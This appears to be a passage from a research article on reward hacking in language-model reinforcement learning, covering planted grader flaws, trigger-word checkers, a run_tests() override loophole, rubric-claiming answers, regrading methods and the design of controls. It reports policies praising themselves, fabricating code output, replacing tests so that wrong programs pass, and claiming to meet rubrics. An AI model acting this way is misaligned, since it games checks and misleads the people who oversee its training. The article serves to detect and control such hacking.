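| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Most of the ranges are narrow, so the choice of thresholds matters little for those runs. The format run has a wider range because its shortcut spread slowly. Qwen3-4B used the required format only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A shortcut that is hard for the model to produce takes longer to spread, even after the policy has discovered it.

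The rule identifies when the shortcut spreads, which may not be when the answers start to get worse. The quality score cancels out of the gap, so the rule would also give an onset date to a policy whose answers were still improving. The shortcut can also look more common than it is, because the bonus lifts weaker answers into the top-scoring group. An answer with the feature needs a quality score of only 0.49 to qualify, while an answer without it needs 0.99. Also requiring a minimum gap guards against this.

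Known onsets are useful for testing detection methods. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy rewards from each hacked run, but not the separate quality scores. The better version of the agent missed the official onsets by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

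### Predicting the onset from early answers

The odds ratio in the table measures whether the feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps and counted an answer as good if its quality score was above 0.5. If B is the share of good answers that contain the feature, and C is the share of the other answers that contain it, then

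odds ratio = [B / (1 − B)] / [C / (1 − C)].

For example, if 10% of good answers and 20% of the others contain self-praise, the odds ratio is 0.111/0.25, or about 0.44. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, and a value below 1 means it is less common.

Among the six runs that hacked, those with lower odds ratios tended to start later. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever makes those answers good. When it mostly accompanies poor answers, the reward for quality discourages it, and the policy takes longer to learn that the feature increases its reward.

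The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and with six runs, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time. The paper's follow-up also counts against the explanation. The researchers repeated the VerInstruct format run and the HealthBench lexical run with the bonus set to 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated odds ratios from the first 30 steps as well as the first 60. In five of the six resulting comparisons between the two runs, the format run had the higher odds ratio but the later onset, the opposite of the prediction. The paper nevertheless states that the relationship held at every bonus size.

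The onset came earlier with a larger bonus. In the HealthBench lexical run, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

### The run without a planted flaw

The control run shows what the same training achieves without a planted feature to exploit. Wang and colleagues tested the finished models on a benchmark close to the training task and on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers. For VerInstruct, the closer benchmark was IFBench, which uses programs to check whether a model followed instructions.

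| Model | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | Arena-Hard | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No planted flaw | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | no hacking | – |
| Tone | no hacking | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

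The self-praise flaw did the most damage. It left both models below their starting scores, by 8.0 points on IFBench and 6.7 on HealthBench, so comparing scores before and after training would have revealed the problem.

On HealthBench, the control model gained 4.6 points over its starting score, while the same training with lexical and tone flaws planted in the grader raised the score by only 1.6 and 0.4 points. The flaws therefore reduced the gain by 3.0 and 4.2 points, most of the improvement the control achieved. Without the control, a team would probably have seen the small gains and concluded that training had helped a little.

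Arena-Hard ranked two of the VerInstruct models in the wrong order. It gave the self-praising model 10.5 and the control 8.5, although the self-praising model was 9.6 points worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores for some of the same features they had planted. If so, the judge has the same weakness as the reward, and a team that checked its hacked model only on Arena-Hard would have been falsely reassured. However, the difference is only 2 points, from one run of each kind, and among the HealthBench models Arena-Hard put the self-praising model below the control. The results are better evidence that a general benchmark can miss this kind of damage than that it usually rewards it.

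### Planted errors in automatic checkers

The same design works when a program checks the answers, in which case the true accuracy is known exactly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. In the flawed runs, the checker also accepted any wrong answer that contained a certain word.

When the word was "python", a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters ended with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. It had learned to write Python code that it could not run and to make up the output. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy ended at 64.3%. That model mostly opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. Random errors did far less harm, and accuracy still reached 82.2% after training with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

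A policy that always used the trigger word earned the full reward for every answer, so it had nothing more to gain from being right. This was not true in CHERRL, which is probably part of why "python" did so much more damage than any of the features there.

To find out what separates a harmless trigger from a disastrous one, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase they first calculated the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under a correct checker, of the answers that contain the phrase. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the model's other answers to the same question, and negative if they are right less often. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

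| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that accompanies wrong answers is the most dangerous, because the policy finds it quickly and learns the bad habits that come with it. A rarer such phrase tends to disappear before it spreads. Phrases that accompany right answers spread, but accuracy stalls instead of collapsing.

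Wang and colleagues' odds ratio measures much the same thing as the conditional advantage, and their results fit this account in one respect. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio on both datasets and caused the greatest loss, although the policy discovered it last.

The flaw's overall error rate did not reliably predict its effect. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted such answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. A team therefore cannot judge a checker safe just because it rarely errs on the starting model's answers.

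The main results held across three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it.

### A checker that ignores most of the answer

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, planted a different flaw. The policy had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker compared only the last two digits with the correct answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so the policy could pass by copying it. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose to 99.4%, while the share that were fully correct fell to 2.2%.

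Simple arithmetic describes how both can happen at once. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, correctness is p(1 − q), and it changes over time at the rate

(1 − q) · (rate of change of p) − p · (rate of change of q).

The first term is the gain from more answers being accepted, and the second is the loss from wrong answers making up more of the accepted ones. Correctness falls whenever the second term is larger. By the end of this experiment, q was about 98%.

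Whether training improves correctness depends on the starting value of q. In a simplified model of training, Moya and colleagues found that correctness kept rising when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were. Their language model probably started with a high q, because they had deliberately included as many examples of the shortcut as of correct answers in its supervised fine-tuning. Their experiment therefore shows how training amplifies a shortcut the model has already been taught, but not whether a model would have found it without those examples.

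As a comparison, they trained the same model with an added correction based on true correctness labels for some of the accepted answers. With labels for a quarter of those answers, correctness reached 95.2%, so the model could learn the task.

Moya and colleagues also proved that no method can detect accepted errors from the checker's verdicts and the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The detection agent in CHERRL does not contradict this, because it used outside knowledge, such as the fact that users do not want answers that praise themselves.

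### A coding loophole that can be switched off

A public coding testbed lets researchers compare training with and without a loophole on the same problems. Qwen3-4B writes solutions to medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but does not show it. When the loophole is on, the model can replace the real tests by writing its own run_tests(), which can let a wrong program pass. Writing this function has no effect when the loophole is off.

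Before training, the model tried this in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the loophole, hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps, although nothing in the prompt encouraged it. On new problems, these models hacked about 79% of the time, while those trained without the loophole almost never did. Since the problems and training method were the same, the loophole must have caused the difference. Any proposed fix should match the runs without the loophole, making hacking as rare and leaving the model at least as good at programming.

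Some of the 79% may reflect confusion about what the function was for. In a single run where the prompt explained that run_tests() raises an error when a test fails, the model still learned to hack, but the hacking rate fell to about 21%.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used the same loophole and a second one in 325 training runs, enough to measure how much the onset varies by chance. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers hack. They trained ten models in each of eight set-ups and used the median onset of five to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average. Each onset in CHERRL comes from a single run, so the order of steps 91 and 116 could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the much larger difference between steps 68 and 478.

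A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. Changing the order of the problems or the number of answers per problem also moved the onset, even with the same starting model.

Onsets from different projects can't be compared either. Deng and colleagues marked the onset when half of all answers were hacks, whereas the rule in CHERRL can be met when the shortcut appears in as few as 16%.

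### Whether natural flaws behave the same way

Researchers choose planted flaws that a policy can find and exploit, so these experiments may exaggerate the danger from flaws that graders already have. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a natural flaw. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct five times on these original tests and five times on a later set with about 105 tests per exercise.

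The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected what the models learned. On new exercises, models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not rise during the 400 steps of the main runs or in a continuation to 800 steps, so the policy had not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. Two other families of models gave similar results. But all the models were small, so stronger models or much longer runs might still exploit such gaps.

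One likely reason for the difference is that a gap in the tests for one exercise helps only with that exercise. The word "python" worked on every question, so each success on one question reinforced a behavior that also worked on the others.

Natural flaws can be just as harmful as planted ones when one trick works everywhere. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the most important factor is whether the policy can learn to trigger the error, not how often the error occurs at first. In one case they describe, an LLM judge tended to accept answers that opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Planted flaws are therefore a reasonable model for a judge that wrongly accepts a particular phrase or style, but a poor one for scattered gaps in a set of tests.

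Wang and colleagues think that the two CHERRL runs without hacking had planted features too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. A remedy tested in one of these runs, with no untreated run for comparison, would have seemed to work perfectly. A team that uses a planted flaw to test a remedy therefore has to show first that the flaw produces hacking without the remedy.

CHERRL also used only one policy model, with 4 billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions about images with a reward that favoured refusing to answer. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% with 32 billion. But 18.3% is still substantial, and in the arithmetic experiment a 32-billion-parameter model collapsed just as the small ones did.

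Another weakness is that CHERRL measures quality with an LLM judge. The judge serves the same purpose as the gold reward model in the earlier overoptimization experiments, except that its score is also part of the policy's training reward. A policy could therefore exploit the judge's natural flaws in every arm, including the control run, which removes only the planted flaw. If the judge itself gives slightly higher scores to self-praise, the quality score will also understate the damage.

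Two of the authors scored a sample of answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is reasonably close, but a single average cannot show whether the judge was less accurate on hacked answers, where its accuracy matters most. The IFBench results are stronger evidence of harm because they do not depend on scores from an LLM.

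## Grading the same answers again

The planted-flaw experiments needed a separate training run for every comparison. A team can avoid these runs by regrading answers that the models have already written, changing only the grader or its instructions, and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

The team has to regrade the starting model's answers too, because a stricter grader lowers almost every score. Here is an invented example.

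| Grading | Starting model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Stricter | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The trained model's score falls by 0.35, more than its whole gain of 0.30, but the starting model's score also falls, by 0.15, so a third of the gain remains (0.10/0.30). The other two thirds came from something the original grader rewarded and the stricter one did not. The team cannot tell from the scores whether that something was worthless, so they still have to read some of the answers.

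### Answers that claimed to meet the rubric

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small Qwen models to answer science questions. Each question had a rubric, and a judge, Qwen3-32B, decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. The researchers compared two ways of preparing a model for this training, both of which used a larger "teacher" model that could see the rubric:

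- In the SFT recipe, the teacher wrote complete answers, with instructions to maximise the rubric score, and the small model learned to imitate them.
- In the distillation recipe, the small model wrote the answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the two models scored similarly, 0.830 for the SFT recipe and 0.894 for distillation. But the SFT-recipe model had started claiming that its answers met the criteria. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it said that the derivation was complete and that the response was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. The distillation model answered the same question with actual formulas and scored 0.648. The SFT-recipe model's claims resemble the self-praise that researchers planted in CHERRL,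 but here nobody had planted a reward for them.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect in four steps.

1. A program searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or claimed to be correct, well structured or long enough. It flagged 75.2% of answers from the SFT recipe and 1.7% from distillation.
2. The same judge regraded the flagged answers. Its new instructions were to give no credit for such claims alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.
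3. The researchers removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.
4. They recalculated the scores with the original weights. Answers that the program had not flagged kept their old scores.

The SFT recipe's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and distillation's from 0.894 to 0.889. Nearly all of the SFT recipe's fall came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the average to 0.422 before the researchers checked any quotations. The judge and the rubric stayed the same, so a change of judge cannot explain the fall.

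Random variation in the judge's verdicts cannot explain the drop either. The flagged answers lost an average of 0.57 points each (0.426/0.752). *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which scores records of AI agents' work from 0 to 1, found a median difference of 0.04 when the same judge rescored a record and 0.08 when a different judge did.

The false credit also left the model with less to learn from. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight of its answers received full marks, so the rubric score could not distinguish answers that contained a real derivation from answers that only claimed to contain one.

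### What the phrase search could miss

The small fall for distillation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge regraded only the 1.7% of answers that were flagged. Scores on these rubrics run from 0 to 1, so the average could not have fallen by more than 0.017. The distillation model rarely used the listed phrases, but this doesn't show that the other 98.3% of its answers deserved their scores.

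Another run in the same study shows that a hack can easily escape such a search. The researchers asked the teacher for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score, and the trained model learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the performance implications. The judge gave this response 30 out of 30.

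An outline like this may contain no claim of success, so the researchers wrote a new rule to flag answers with at least five bullet points starting with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 it flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362. Both rules target hacks that someone had already noticed.

A team could guard against this by also regrading a random sample of unflagged answers from each model. If those answers also lose a lot of credit, either the hack extends beyond the flagged answers or the new instructions are too harsh. For example, asking for quotations can unfairly lower the grade of a good answer whose support is spread over many lines.

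In a separate test on new questions, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini regrade every answer, with similar instructions about unsupported claims. The SFT recipe scored 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while distillation scored 0.735 and 0.829. The SFT recipe was again behind, but only by 0.053 and 0.014, compared with 0.485 in the main analysis. The answers, the judge and the instructions all differed between the two tests, so it is unclear why the gap was smaller. GPT-4o-mini may have been more lenient, since its instructions allowed it to withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that an answer had used a shortcut.

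### Rephrasing the answers

A team can also keep the grader and reword the answers. If a reward reflects sound reasoning, the answer should still earn it after a paraphrase that preserves the reasoning.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried this with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, using one such reward model, Skywork. They then collected its solutions to AIME 2025 problems and scored them before and after rephrasing. The average reward was 0.246 for the starting model, 0.641 for the trained model and 0.472 for the trained model's rephrased solutions. The share of the gain that disappeared was

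(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%.

The 57% that survived rephrasing was not real improvement either. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%, so the reward model must have been giving high scores to wrong solutions. Rephrasing doesn't change the underlying argument, which can still score well if it is elaborate but mistaken. The 43% therefore measures only how much of the reward depended on wording, and the undeserved share was much larger.

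Rephrasing can also damage an answer, for example by making a clear step vague. Tiwari and colleagues do not report how much reward the starting model's solutions lost when rephrased, but in another part of the study, which used a larger Skywork model, rephrasing lowered the reward for ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. If the starting model's solutions lost the same amount, the share that depended on wording would drop from 43% to about 38%, and the main finding would still hold.

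*RATE* (2024) measures which features a reward model favours by rewriting each answer twice. The first rewrite changes the feature under study, and the second changes it back. Because both versions have been rewritten, comparing them with each other instead of with the original cancels much of the rewriter's own influence.

Some hacks would pass the rephrasing test. When Tiwari and colleagues used a different reward model, which penalised a solution for its worst step, the policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned the maximum reward without solving any problems. A paraphrase of that sentence would also contain no mistakes, so it would probably have scored just as well.

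### Stricter tests and new problems

The natural way to regrade computer programs is to run more tests on them. In Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises, the policy trained on the original, weaker tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the one trained on a larger set. When Zhang graded the first policy's training answers on both sets together, 49.97% passed, compared with 50.42% of the second policy's answers on the larger set, so the first policy's advantage in reward had come from the lenient tests.

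A held-out test uses exercises absent from training, so it requires new answers but no new training. Unlike regrading old answers, it can show whether the model learned anything that carries over to new exercises. The new answers also have to be graded with the larger set of tests.

The two policies scored almost the same on new exercises. A table in the survey by Gupta and Joshi lists the two gaps between the trained policies, 8.37 and 0.20 points, side by side, and readers could easily mistake them for a rise in reward and a rise in accuracy. Both policies improved on the starting model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new exercises from the same collection, so the training had worked under either reward.

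The larger set of tests also contained errors. It rejected 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded, and Zhang classified all of them under written rules. Only 47.57% were definitely wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Many of the others failed because a new test was faulty, used an input the exercise did not allow, or expected a different convention. Under an early version of the rules, the share was 68.84%. A team that trusted the stricter tests would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as there were.

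### Scoring what the reward leaves out

Sometimes the grader is accurate but checks only part of the task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that combine a request with a constraint, such as explaining a concept and ending every sentence with an emoji. A program rewards the model only for meeting the constraint. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer met the request. The table gives averages over five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

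| Training | Constraints met | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Training on the constraint reward greatly improved the program's score, but that score didn't measure whether a response answered the user's question. When a user asked what a Python function did, and wanted no word repeated more than five times, one model met the constraint by answering "config".

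Constraints can make a good answer harder to write, which might explain some of the loss of quality. The judge also rated each answer against the request alone, so it might have marked answers down for an odd format that the constraint required. Yoon and colleagues therefore looked separately at prompts where the model had met the constraint both before and after training. Quality still fell by 1.26 points. The starting model had explained the Python function properly within the word limit, so the limit did not require the later answer to be worse. Where the model met the constraint only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points.

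CALIF is the researchers' remedy. It measures how probable the starting model finds an answer when it sees the request without the constraint, averaged over tokens on a log scale. Before training, it calculates two reference values from the starting model's own answers, one written with the constraint (the lower limit) and one without it (the upper limit). The reward is then

- the constraint score, if the new answer is below the lower limit,
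- the constraint score plus 0.1, if the answer is between the limits and meets at least one constraint,
- zero, if the answer is above the upper limit.

The upper limit exists because very predictable text can also be bad. When the researchers simply rewarded high probability, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote long, repetitive answers, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91 even though it met more constraints than before. With CALIF, quality fell by only 0.28 points where the model newly met the constraint. But the model also met fewer constraints than with ordinary training, so the experiment does not show that a model could make the whole 18-point gain without losing quality.

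### Choosing the second grader

For open-ended answers, the second grader is usually a stronger language model, which has biases too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore grades the policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge always scores answers 0.1 points higher, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap is the sign of hacking. This works as long as the biases don't change. If the stronger judge scores long answers lower and the policy's answers get longer, the gap will widen even if the extra text is useful. If the policy exploits a flaw that both judges share, the gap will not widen.

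Using several judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* regraded answers with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and used their unanimous verdicts. These judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were only about as useful as two independent judges.

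A better judge also cannot fix a bad rubric. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study found that a strong training judge did not give undeserved credit more often as training went on. Yet judges comparing the answers without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Regrading with the same rubric would not have revealed this, so at least one regrade should leave the rubric out.

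The second grader must also be able to recognise the policy's mistakes, which is harder when the policy is strong. In a side experiment, Zhang asked two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to pick out the wrong programs among those that had passed the original tests. Their AUCs were 0.894 and 0.786 on programs by the small trained policy, but only 0.617 and 0.639 on programs they had written themselves, where 0.5 is guessing. The stronger models' mistakes were probably harder to spot. Self-favouritism does not seem to explain the drop, because the models did no better on each other's programs. A regrade that catches most of a small research model's hacks may therefore miss many of a leading model's.

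## How to build a control for reward hacking

In the opening example, the assistant's answers grew from 150 words to 300 during training while the reward rose by two points. To learn whether the answers improved, and whether the reward model caused the improvement, the company can combine controls that other teams have tried separately. It needs several training runs, a measure of quality chosen before training, and enough judgments to tell a real difference from chance.

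### The arms

Only the reward should differ between the trained arms, so they also need the same order of prompts and the same limit on answer length. The second column of the table lists anything else that should stay fixed.

| Arm | Also held fixed | Result that points to hacking | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model with its best prompt, no training | Test questions and raters | None by itself | The starting model scored badly only because of its prompt or answer format |
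| Real reward | – | The reward rises while quality stalls or falls | None by itself |
| Placebo reward: the real scores, shuffled among the answers to each prompt | Average and spread of the scores | Answers are worse with the real reward than with the placebo | Any further training would have produced the gain |
| Shortcut-only reward, such as a length formula | Spread of the scores | The reward model scores these answers highly, but they are no better than the placebo policy's | The shortcut alone would have produced the gain |
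| Repaired grader, with a known flaw removed | The rest of the reward | Answers are better than with the real reward, and the exploit is rarer | The task or the prompts held quality down, not the flaw |
| True-quality reward, such as an answer key | – | Quality rises here but not with the real reward | The policy could not have learned the task |

Earlier versions of these arms include the length formula, the coin-toss reward, the grader without a planted flaw and the reward for correct answers. Few teams can afford to run all six arms. For this assistant, the doubled length is the obvious explanation to test, so the length-only arm should come first and the placebo second. The repaired-grader arm is useful only once the company knows of a flaw to repair.

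Open-ended questions rarely have an answer key, but the company can cheaply check whether there was room to improve. It can have specialists pick the best of eight answers from the starting model, then ask other specialists to compare the picks with ordinary answers. If the picks are clearly better, the starting model can already write better answers than it usually does, and a good reward could make them more common.

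The rewards in different arms should also be on the same scale. If the company multiplies every reward by a constant c, the objective becomes

c · E[r] − β · KL, which has the same best policy as E[r] − (β/c) · KL.

Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. If the length formula's scores vary twice as much as the reward model's, the length-only policy effectively trains under half the penalty and may change more for that reason alone. To prevent this, the company can scale both rewards to the same standard deviation on the starting model's answers. GRPO already divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so the problem mainly concerns PPO. The arms will still end at different distances from the SFT model, so the company should report each arm's KL divergence from it.

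Finally, each arm needs a check that it worked as intended. A length-only policy whose answers never got longer is no test of length.

### An invented study with four arms

Suppose the company runs four of the arms. Specialists who do not know which model wrote an answer mark whether it fully and correctly answers the question, and "quality" is the percentage of answers that do. Suppose for now that the figures contain no random error.

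| Arm | Quality | Average length | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, best prompt | 50 | 150 words | 0 |
| Placebo reward | 54 | 155 words | 0.1 |
| Length-only reward | 58 | 300 words | 1.6 |
| Real reward | 60 | 300 words | 2.0 |

The company may draw four conclusions about these training procedures:

- Training with the real reward raised quality by 10 points.
- The same kind of training raised it by 4 points when the reward carried no information.
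- The information in the reward model's scores was worth 6 points (60 − 54).
- The reward model did only 2 points better than a formula that ignores what the answer says.

Although the subtraction is correct, the averages don't support dividing the 10 points into 4 for extra training, 4 for length and 2 for content, because two arms can reach similar averages in different ways. Out of 100 questions, the length-only policy answers 8 more than the starting model, and the real-reward policy answers 10 more. Those 10 may include all of the 8 or none of them. If they include none, the real-reward policy learned something quite different from the length-only policy, despite their close scores. The company can find out by comparing the arms question by question.

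A fifth arm shows the problem more clearly. Suppose the company repairs the reward model so that it no longer favours length, then trains another policy, which scores 59 for quality with answers of 150 words. Length alone added 8 points to the starting score and the reward without length added 9. These gains sum to 17, but the full reward added only 10. Both probably fixed many of the same answers, such as those missing a necessary step. If the fifth arm had scored 55 instead, just above the placebo, the real reward's gain would have depended heavily on length.

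Extra training may also affect each arm differently. In the mathematics experiments, the coin-toss reward pushed the model towards writing code, while the reward for correct answers eventually pushed it back towards words.

None of the four quality scores is evidence of hacking, since quality rose along with the reward. The length-only policy had 80% of the real-reward policy's increase in reward score (1.6 out of 2.0) and 80% of its gain in quality, so the reward model does not seem to have rewarded length too much. If the length-only policy's quality had been 54, like the placebo's, the reward model would have been adding a lot to the score for words that the specialists did not value.

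If the real-reward policy had scored 53, it would have been 3 points above the starting model but 1 point below the placebo policy, so the reward model's information would have made the answers slightly worse.

### Choosing the measure and keeping it out of training

Before training, the company should decide what to measure, at which steps, and which two arms to compare first. Otherwise it can look at ten measures and report only the one that improved.

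*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) followed this practice in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. In one, agents worked on a new problem after seeing a record of teammates' work on an earlier one. 70% of agents cheated when the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 32% when the record was empty. Seeing the cheat therefore raised the rate by 38 percentage points. Without the comparison group, a reader might have attributed the full 70% to it. Other experiments changed only the cheat's label, from "accepted" to "rejected", and most agents still copied it.

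The company also must not use the specialists' marks to choose β, the stopping point or the reward model, unless it sets aside new questions for the final comparison.

Raters should see answers from all the arms mixed together in random order, with nothing to identify the model. They also need enough time to find mistakes. To measure how much, the company can insert known errors into some good answers, give different raters 5, 20 or 60 minutes per answer, and count the errors they find. If raters given five minutes find only a third of the inserted errors, they will also miss most of the mistakes made by a persuasive but inaccurate policy.

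The raters should judge several checkpoints from each arm, because a comparison of final scores can miss a decline in quality during training. Suppose the real-reward policy had a quality of 57 a quarter of the way through training, 63 halfway and 60 at the end, while its reward rose throughout. The finished policy would beat every control, even though its quality would have fallen by 3 points in the second half of the run.

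If an exploit is specific enough to count, the company should also count how often it occurs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this for programming problems that agents could pass by editing the tests or copying the expected outputs into the code. It used extra tests, an LLM judge and a detector for edited test files to find hacks, then compared all three with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little. A team with a different task would have to repeat the comparison, since a judge may be much worse at spotting a subtle error in a medical answer than at spotting an edited test file.

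### How the answer extractor can change the result

Even a task with exact answers needs a program to find the final answer in the model's text. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that this step alone can shift scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. In another study they cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the correct one.

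A small 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct shows how this can reverse a conclusion about training. The prompt asked the model to solve a school mathematics problem and put its answer inside a pair of tags. The experimenter compared three ways of marking the same 500 answers from the untrained model:

- Accepting an answer if the correct number appeared anywhere in the text gave an accuracy of 38.4%.
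- Taking the last number in the text gave 26.6%.
- Taking only the number inside the tags gave 9.2%.

A language model that read each answer in full put accuracy at 28.0%, so the last number was the best guide.

The experimenter then trained the model with the most lenient scoring method as the reward. Accuracy rose from 37.7% to 49.8% by that method and from 25.8% to 33.5% by the last number. But the share of answers using the tags fell from 39.0% to 6.2%, so a program that read only the tags could have accepted at most 6.2% of answers, fewer than before training. The same run would have looked like a large gain, a moderate gain or a loss, depending on the scoring method.

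When the trained model gave its single most probable answer and the language model graded it, accuracy was 46%, the same as before training. That test had only 50 questions, so the standard error was about 7 points, and every run used one seed. The experiment cannot show how much the model really improved, but it does show why a team should settle on its extractor and sampling method before training.

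### How many comparisons and how many runs

The company may also want to know whether people prefer the real-reward policy's answers to the placebo policy's. If raters had no preference, each policy would win 50% of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to detect a true win rate p is

n = [1.96 · √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55 this is (0.98 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780.

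| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 65% | about 85 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. The comparisons also have to be independent, ideally on 780 different prompts. If three raters judge each of 260 prompts, they will often agree because they are reading the same two answers. The effective number of comparisons is

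(number of verdicts) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of raters per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 780 verdicts are worth only 390.

More comparisons make the estimate for one trained policy more precise, but they don't measure how much results vary between training runs with different random seeds. Suppose the company measures a policy's win rate against the fixed SFT model with 780 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run, the total standard error is √(1.8² + 3²), or 3.5 points, and more comparisons can't bring it below 3. If the company trains five policies and gives each 156 comparisons, the standard error falls to √(1.8² + 3²/5), or 2.2 points, with the same total number of comparisons.

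In the invented study, the real reward beat the length formula by 2 points. If quality also varied between runs by 3 points, detecting a true 2-point difference would take about 35 runs of each arm, even with perfect measurement of every policy. Hardly any team can afford that many. It would be more honest to report that the study could not distinguish the two arms and give the interval for the difference. The runs would be better saved for larger effects, such as the 10-point gain over the starting model.

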